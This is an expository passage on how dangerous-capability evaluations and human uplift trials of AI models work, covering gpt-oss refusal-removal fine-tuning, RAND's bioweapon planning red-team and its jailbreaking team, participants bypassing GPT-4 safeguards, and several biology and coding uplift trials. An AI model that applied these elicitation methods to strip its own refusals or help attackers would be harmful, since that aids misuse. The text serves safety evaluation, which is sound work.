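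This is a reasonable standard for an amateur working alone, because a professional team should be able to do better. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could match a hostile state, whose abilities are classified. They grant that such an attacker might find it easier to do the work directly than to get a model to do it, at least while models don't significantly exceed human abilities or allow dangerous automation at scale. Testers also have advantages, such as helpful-only models and the ability to train the model for the task, but they lose these if an attacker steals the weights. Even for misuse, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or drew out too little of what models could do.

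A test team that outperforms every attacker today may not do so for long. Outsiders who build agents, train models or share prompts keep improving their methods and often publish them, so attackers can use them for free.

Findings in cyber research can go out of date quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, found that almost nobody could complete the harder simulated attacks, with or without the AI models of 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later tested the coding agent Claude Code on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its prompts contained no meaningful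 security knowledge, and its overseers did little beyond dealing with stalled processes. Both the models and the tools had changed, so this doesn't show that anyone had under-elicited the earlier models. But the trial had finished only that January, and anyone who used it to reassure the public about AI in general would have been wrong within months.

For a closed model, the natural way to account for later improvements in elicitation is to retest periodically. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can try the latest outside methods on the same model and restrict access if the result changes. Each result then needs to hold only until the next test, with a safety margin for improvements in between. AISI considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time.

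This reply seems largely right, provided the weights stay secure, the tests are frequent enough, and the developer learns of new methods about as soon as attackers do. Retesting can't undo harm that happened in the meantime, but it does replace the hopeless task of anticipating every future method with an expensive but manageable one.

### Elicitation by training

Retesting offers much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by training it further.

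OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve 264 hacking challenges using a command line and a browser.

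The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use the browser. It beat a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On external tests by SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average. Training had less effect on hacking ability. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

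Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to improve the hacking score, including training the model to imitate successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. None came close to closing the gap with o3. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of the software for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

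OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level for both biology and cyberattacks. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained versions of gpt-oss were below High too. The comparison with o3 is fairly cautious, since o3 did not receive the same specialised training for these tests, but the conclusion depends partly on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly.

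This is strong evidence that an attacker could not gain a dangerous capability by training the model and then running it alone. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who also steers the trained model. Experts helped write some of the training and test material, but none worked alongside the model during the tests to correct its mistakes or rescue it from dead ends. Many of the hacking failures were ones a person might fix, such as poor time management and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

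Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's best performance for other reasons too. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Better methods may also have appeared since August 2025. OpenAI can retest gpt-oss with them, but if the model does much better, it can't withdraw the copies people already have.

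## How a controlled uplift trial measures what a model adds

When experts steer or train a model to succeed at a task, they show what people can do with it, but usually not what the same people could have done without it. A controlled uplift trial provides that comparison. But it is a poor way to look for the model's performance ceiling, because participants use the model only as well as they know how.

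### Two possible outcomes for each person

The model's effect on a novice attempting a task is the difference between how she would do with the model and how she would do with only the internet. Nobody can observe both, because after one attempt she is no longer new to the task.

Researchers can still estimate the average effect, which is the success rate if everyone had the model minus the success rate if nobody did. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that on average the two groups match in knowledge, persistence and everything else that affects success, including things nobody thought to measure. The control group's success rate is then a fair estimate of how the model group would have done without the model. Chance can still make the groups differ, but these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

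This reasoning assumes that everyone in the model group gets the same model, and that no participant's result depends on anyone else's group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that such assumptions are unusually hard to meet with language models, because the models change quickly and are already part of people's everyday work.

In the invented table earlier, the model raises novices' success rate from 6% to 9%. Statisticians call this average effect of 3 percentage points the risk difference, and the ratio of 1.5 the risk ratio. ("Risk" comes from medicine and here means the chance of success.) Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides successes per failure in the group with the model by successes per failure in the group without it. For the novices the odds ratio is 1.55, close to the risk ratio. For the domain experts, who go from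 50% to 65%, the risk ratio is 1.3 but the odds ratio is 1.86. Anyone who mistook 1.86 for the risk ratio would think the model had nearly doubled the experts' success rate.

A small average effect also doesn't prove that the model helps almost nobody, because the people it misleads can offset the people it helps. The trial would show the same 3-point effect whether the model enabled three novices in every hundred to succeed and misled none, or enabled nine who would otherwise have failed and misled six who would otherwise have succeeded.

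Some people in the model group will ignore the model. Researchers normally count them in that group anyway, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose that only half the novices with access used the model, and that access made no difference to the rest. A 3-point effect across the whole group would then mean a 6-point effect among those who used it. Comparing only the users with the control group would undo the random assignment, because people who choose to use the model may be more diligent, or more stuck, than those who don't.

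*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws 33 recommendations mainly from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It makes intention-to-treat the main analysis and the estimate for actual users a secondary check. That order suits a study of what happens when a company gives its staff a chatbot. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the estimate for users probably deserves more weight, since an attacker who has decided to use a model will presumably use it.

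### Design choices in OpenAI's first trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, which OpenAI believed was then the largest of its kind. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to the internet alone and 25 to the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions about different stages of creating a biological threat. The questions tested whether people could find information, and nobody did laboratory work.

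On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25. On completeness, the difference was 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

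A trial measures uplift for the kind of people who take part in it. The students in OpenAI's trial had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it avoided strong conclusions about students in general. Stronger participants can raise or lower the measured uplift, because they may get more out of the model but have less room to improve. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend measuring participants' subject knowledge and experience with AI before assigning anyone to an arm of the trial. For trials with fewer than 500 people, they recommend then randomising within groups of similar participants, so that the experienced ones don't end up mostly in one arm by chance.

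The version of the model people get also matters. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals, or error messages that looked like them, in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When GPT-4 was used to classify the responses instead, the figures were 28% for the students and 17% for the experts, a proportionally smaller gap. The experts' larger gain could therefore reflect their expertise, the version they used, or both.

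OpenAI taught all participants how to use language models, including how to ask for step-by-step reasoning, how common jailbreaks work and what mistakes to expect. Training usually increases measured uplift, and if only the model group receives it, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and the training. Training everyone avoids the most obvious form of this problem, although lessons in prompting are of little use to people who aren't allowed a chatbot. If a trial is meant to show that a model lacks a capability, too much training is safer than too little, because a real attacker has time to practise.

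The control group could use websites, databases and ordinary search, but not generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone who broke this rule. For the experts, it confiscated phones and had a proctor in the room watching their screens. The *Principles and Guidelines* add that both groups should work in the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that an effect of the interface isn't mistaken for an effect of the model.

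Participants had up to five hours, but only two of the 100 ran out of time and the median was just over three hours, so the limit probably didn't affect the result much. But people who answer a question in half an hour for a study behave differently from people who might work on a plan for months. Extra time can help the control group catch up, as it did in the small Los Alamos experiment, or help the model group learn to use the model better. Researchers can pay for good results to make participants act more like determined attackers, but Paskov and colleagues point out that this also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

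OpenAI's graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4, which prevents open favouritism but can't remove every difference between the groups. Answers from the model group were generally longer and more detailed, and OpenAI suspected that people using only the internet had sometimes found a detail without writing it down. The gain in completeness may therefore partly reflect how much people wrote down. A grader could probably also guess that a long, neatly organised answer came from a chatbot.

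Researchers should also register their main outcome and analysis before they collect any data. OpenAI's trial, for example, had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which allow 50 comparisons. If the model had no effect, about two or three of these would still fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here would lower it to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at that measure, with no correction. Walsh (2024) also pointed this out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A researcher could have reported a positive result from the same data if they had named total accuracy as the single main outcome beforehand, but not if they had picked it afterwards.

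The usual statistical rules protect against false alarms, but in safety testing, as OpenAI noted, missing a real effect is the more serious mistake. The 2026 *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than usual. This is sensible when a company advertises productivity gains, but it also makes it easier for a developer that hopes to find nothing to report "no significant uplift". The paper reduces this problem by also recommending that researchers report effect sizes with confidence intervals, recruit enough participants to detect a plausible effect, and consider tests designed to show that an effect is small.

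The 33 recommendations also include a template for stating results. For the invented novices, the statement would read roughly as follows: over the period of the study, assignment to the model raised novices' success rate on this task by 3 points compared with the internet alone, with a stated margin of error, and any wider claim needs more evidence. Most claims that a model "cannot help" would have to be reworded to fit this template. Nobody has yet tested whether following the recommendations produces better studies.

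### How refusals affected RAND's study

In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, which the report calls LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. Both models were available in the summer of 2023.

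Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological or operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores using their geometric mean, so that a high score could not fully make up for a low one. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

Teams with a language model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain. No team wrote a satisfactory plan. RAND concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

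Refusals may instead explain part of this result. In the chat logs, LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet, which was all the control teams had. Mouton and colleagues thought this probably explained why the LLM A teams scored about the same as the control teams. The comparison therefore can't support a claim that LLM A lacks the capability.

LLM B provided information more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. In the first scenario, the LLM B team said it had been getting the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the twelve, so users' impressions of whether a model helps can be the opposite of its measured effect.

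RAND also added three teams that had no control group of their own. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen. The third, a team skilled at jailbreaking, scored highest, at 5.24. According to the logs, its success on the biology came mainly from careful reading of published papers, and it didn't rely on the model for its main tactics, so its score isn't strong evidence that refusals had hidden the model's abilities. The score may also be too high. Only four experts graded the plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

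Each combination of scenario and model had only one team, so a single unusual team could change the result. In the fourth scenario, both teams with a model beat the control team, but that control team had used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of the exercise. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. More teams would have helped with this problem, but not with the models' refusals. Later trials had more participants and used models that don't refuse.

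### Difficulties special to AI

In mid-2025 Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Biology was the most common subject, and the median study had 110 participants. The interviewees were unusually frank about what goes wrong in these studies, but only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews reveal little about trials inside the companies that claim their models lack a dangerous capability.

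Researchers have to narrow a task to make it measurable. A real attacker could choose between many routes, but a trial usually tests one. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes. The interviewees suggested that organisations build shared libraries of tasks, ask subject experts before a study begins how well each task represents the real one, and score the intermediate steps as well as the final result. A library makes it easier to test more routes, but it can only include those that somebody has thought of.

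Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and they keep improving. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to show little uplift because they didn't know how to use the tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill when they recruit, balance it between the groups, offer training and adjust for it in the analysis. These steps make the comparison fair at the time of the trial, but they don't show what people will be able to do with the same model after two more years of practice, which may matter more to a developer about to release it.

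A model on a company's servers may change during a trial, unlike a drug. One interviewee's team had designed a cybersecurity study around a public model, then found that the model had begun to refuse far more often and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at the same stage of the study, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the result describes a changing model. If it reaches only some participants, people in the model group have received different treatments. The remedy is to freeze the model and record the exact version. Outside researchers need the developer's cooperation for this, but a developer testing its own model does not, so the problem is close to solved for most inability claims.

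Control participants may secretly use AI, which is much easier to get than the treatment in a drug trial. If a fifth of the invented novices in the control group secretly used a model as good as the one under test and benefited as much as anyone else, the control group's success rate would rise from 6% to 6.6%. The measured difference would fall from 3 percentage points to 2.4, and the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.36. Such cheating makes the model look less useful, which favours the developer's claim.

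Researchers can block websites, hand out restricted laptops, monitor what people do, keep the groups apart, or let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they cheated. Some interviewees also suggested removing the data of people who broke the rules. That could make the control group look more capable than it was, because the people who cheated may be the ones who were struggling most. It seems better to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admitted cheating to estimate how much the effect has shrunk. In the example, the gap in actual use between the groups is 80 percentage points instead of 100, so dividing the measured effect of 2.4 by 0.8 gives the original 3. All of this works best over a few hours in a supervised room and is only a partial remedy over weeks of ordinary work.

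Finally, participants know which group they are in. People with the model may try harder because they expect to do well. People without it may get discouraged, which exaggerates the uplift, or they may work harder to show they can manage without it, which hides the uplift. Researchers can conceal group assignments from graders and analysts, but Paskov and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A placebo would have to be a convincing chatbot that doesn't help, and participants would notice within minutes that it wasn't helping.

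### When developers refused to work without AI

A series of studies by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, shows how a control group can become hard to maintain. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks from their own projects. They randomised the tasks instead of the people, so each programmer did some tasks with AI and others without it. This design removes the effect of differences between individuals, which had outweighed everything else in RAND's study.

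Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were skilled people judging their own daily work, yet they were wrong about whether the tool had sped them up or slowed them down. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on experts' ratings of how much a model helped.

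METR began a second study in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the study's data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI. Programmers had taken longer with AI in the first study, but the new estimates were that they took less time. According to METR (2026), the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

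Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. As an invented example, suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on each of 70 tasks and by 50% on each of another 30. The average saving is 18.5%. If programmers withhold half of the 30, the average for the rest falls to about 13%, and if they withhold all 30, it falls to 5%. Random assignment still gives a correct answer about the submitted tasks, but some or all of the tasks that matter most, those where AI saves the most time, are missing.

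An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Other problems had less predictable effects. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit of AI and that programmers were likely faster with it in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much faster.

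Biology trials avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold the tasks where AI would help most. The trials can still miss people who depend on AI and won't volunteer for a study that might take it away. Those people may be the ones who would gain the most from a dangerous model. Around half the students in OpenAI's trial already used language models every day, even with the models of 2023.

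METR considered paying more for shorter, more intensive sessions, or assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI. This second design would reduce selection bias among tasks, but it would increase selection bias among people and make the estimates less precise. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another approach, a November 2026 pilot in which everyone had AI and eight hours to make the same piece of model-training code run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

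Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, so recruitment should be much easier. But the result compares two models, while the safety frameworks mostly use a fixed baseline. To convert the result to a fixed baseline, researchers would need an older trial that compared Opus 4.6 with no AI, on a similar task and with similar people, and they would have to assume that the two effects multiply. For instance, if Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI.

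## What novices achieved with models in trials, and what they left unused

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, found 153 beginners willing to spend eight weeks in a laboratory with or without AI. METR, by contrast, struggled to find programmers who would work without it. In Active Site's trial, beginners with AI models were no more likely than the others to complete the three main tasks. But in a study of biology problems on a computer, with models from the same period, beginners with AI were right about three and a half times as often as those without.

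Both studies contain signs that the novices could have got more from the models. This matters for an inability claim because people may learn to use a model better after its release.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, their report on the Active Site trial, that earlier hands-on trials were mostly very small or short. Participants in the Active Site trial had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

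People in the model group could use, and switch between, any current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Blocked answers are therefore a much less likely explanation for the result than in RAND's earlier study, though the models may still have been trained to refuse some requests.

The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

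The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

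| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

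The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least as large as the observed one, in the models' favour, about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% succeeding with models and 63% without. This comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people after random assignment, although it excluded almost the same number from each group. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

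Because so few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the statistical model's assumptions, there was a 95% probability that the true multiplier lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

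This is probably the most informative number from the trial. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and much of its information presumably comes from pipetting and cell culture, where success was common. The number is less informative about the rare person who can do every task.

### Progress through the steps

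The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task are cumulative, and anyone who reaches the fourth has already passed the first three. If models mainly lead more people to start a task, the model group will be ahead at the first step and may stay ahead for several more without any further help. The count also depends on how researchers define the steps. In each group, 13% reached the intermediate goal that researchers had registered in advance for virus production. The 22-step analysis used an easier intermediate goal for that task, and the model group was ahead on it.

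A second statistical model used the furthest step each person reached, which avoids counting the same progress repeatedly. It gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that people with AI models tended to get further. So the AI models probably helped novices make progress, especially at the beginning. In cloning, for example, people with AI models requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

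Experts had expected novices to do much better. Before they knew the result, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated beginners in general, and also expected models to more than double the success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They thought that even a fivefold uplift in a future repeat would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they took laboratory skill to be only one of the things an attacker needs.

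### What the trial simplified

Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to set one up or acquire materials. It also gave them the tasks separately, and nobody had to complete a project from beginning to end. The cloning task was simpler than cloning usually is in practice. Success at all three core tasks is therefore far from enough to show that someone could complete such a project independently.

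Other features made the trial harder than real life. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they couldn't message or email anyone for help. They worked alone and only during the sessions, and were not supposed to study at home. A determined attacker would face none of these restrictions and could keep going after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

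The trial offers no evidence on how these choices affected measured uplift, as opposed to success. Models might help most with planning and organising a whole project, and the trial left out some of that work. They might also make more mistakes on a longer project, giving a novice more chances to be misled.

### Did the novices underuse the models?

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some used the models heavily and others hardly at all. About 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph would seem a natural way to ask about unhealthy cells or an unfamiliar machine. The true percentage may be lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude, which produced about a quarter of the model text participants received.

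Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which is plausible for work that people learn by watching. The survey compared YouTube with each model separately, so it doesn't show that participants valued YouTube more than all their models together. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

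Neither the amount of text novices exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues could not test this for the harder tasks, because too few people succeeded at them. If novices were leaving much of the models' ability unused, one might expect those who used the models more to succeed more often. The researchers see the result as evidence that more use does not simply lead to better results, and suggest that effective use may need more skill than participants had.

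This evidence is fairly weak. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help than those whose cells were thriving, which would hide a real benefit. The amount of text is also a poor measure of how well somebody uses a model, since a confused conversation can be very long. Finally, the estimates are imprecise. For text, the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have been substantially helpful or somewhat harmful.

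But the same data don't show that anyone failed because they underused the models. The figure for images shows that many people ignored that feature, but nobody knows how many more of them would have succeeded if they had used it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some of the people with models to receive coaching throughout the trial, then compare them with people who had the same models and no coaching.

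### What went wrong in the cloning task

The best evidence about why models helped so little comes from a later review of the trial's records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them.

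In the original analysis, choosing the right materials had looked easy. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 had apparently requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most people seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

According to the notebooks, however, many people had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones, then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41% at the practical stage, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding.

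In the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice about this step. So about half of the people who got as far as requesting materials had a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of these people might have failed in the laboratory even with a workable plan. The 41% may also be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who found a workable plan may have been more careful in their practical work.

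This affects how long the trial can support an inability claim. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, better models might have made little difference to novices for some time, but better models can remove the obstacle of bad advice much sooner. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and cope much better with poorly written prompts. They expect future trials with these models could find more uplift.

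### The case for description

The reanalysis also bears on an argument about how researchers should run such trials. After their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should aim for "description over power". They argued that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record each participant's mistakes at every stage and observe how people react to the model's answers.

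The researchers' own results show why they had little faith in counting successes. Four people in the model group succeeded, compared with three in the other group, but a laboratory test detected the intended protein in samples from only three of the four and two of the three. Counting only those people leaves the gap in percentage points unchanged but raises the ratio from 1.3 to 1.5. Staff also helped people who were stuck, including with their prompts, so the model group's scores partly reflect expert assistance.

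The observations were more useful. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it frequently gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. In the pilot, participants used OpenAI's o1 through text. It seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task so that people can attempt each segment even if they failed the previous one. Otherwise, researchers learn little about the later stages from people who fail early.

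They go too far in dismissing hypothesis tests. They argue that decisions about uplift do not currently need an unambiguous yes or no, but a developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards does need one. Watching five people use a model can't show how often it would help a thousand. But the Active Site trial had random assignment, a registered analysis and 153 participants, and its main result still didn't show whether the novices had failed because of poor manual skill or bad advice. Researchers needed the notebooks and transcripts to find that out. Describing what participants did seems most valuable as an addition to a randomised trial, because it helps predict whether the result will hold for the next model.

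### Much larger gains on a computer

Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, which provides data and testing for AI developers, ran the on-screen study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports results from eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that took up to 13 hours. Participants with models could choose among several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

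The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper labels this interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5, which is still far larger than any effect in the Active Site trial.

The evidence is narrower than the eight task sets suggest. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between using models and not using them from one task to the next. This allowed the researchers to compare each person's results with and without models, but the order was fixed, not random. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with or without models.

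Models improved scores on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, novices scored 0.28 out of 1 with models and 0.05 without them. Experts using the internet scored 0.22. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may be well below what experts could achieve.

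The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without them. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the control group didn't have to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from this task.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. The researchers used simple prompts when they tested the models alone. A novice who pasted each question into a strong model and copied its answer would probably have done better than the average participant, who had the same kind of model and much more time.

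That wasn't true of every task set. On questions about human pathogens, novices with models and models alone both scored about 0.41. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, novices with models scored 0.28, while the best model alone scored 0.21. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. They may be right, but a few participants had found the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

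### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation is that in an on-screen task, a participant who gets a correct answer from the model only has to submit it. In a laboratory, someone has to turn the answer into a sequence of physical actions over several days and notice when something goes wrong.

The test questions also supply expertise, because an expert has usually written them, chosen the relevant facts and used the right technical terms. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to decide which facts to mention and may not know the words for them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests that use images selected for scientific papers may miss much of this.

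The control groups' success rates also differed. Novices without models got about 5% of the on-screen answers right, which leaves room for a twentyfold improvement. In cell culture, 55% of the control group succeeded, so the largest possible risk ratio was 1.8. People without models could also watch videos and try again for weeks in the lab, whereas a novice who can't answer a difficult virology question after an hour of searching may not get much further with more time. But a high baseline can't explain the results for cloning and virus production, where fewer than one in five of the control group succeeded and models still didn't produce a large gain.

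The cloning errors make it harder to separate thinking from doing. Choosing the right pieces of DNA was an on-screen task within a laboratory trial, and the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong for their users. High average scores on biology questions did not guarantee good advice at the step on which everything else depended. One mistake can ruin a project with many steps, even though it would lose only one mark on a set of separate questions.

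### Four parts of the shortfall

Novices can fall short of the performance ceiling in at least four areas: access, prompting, error-spotting and physical skill. Improving one may help little unless the others improve too.

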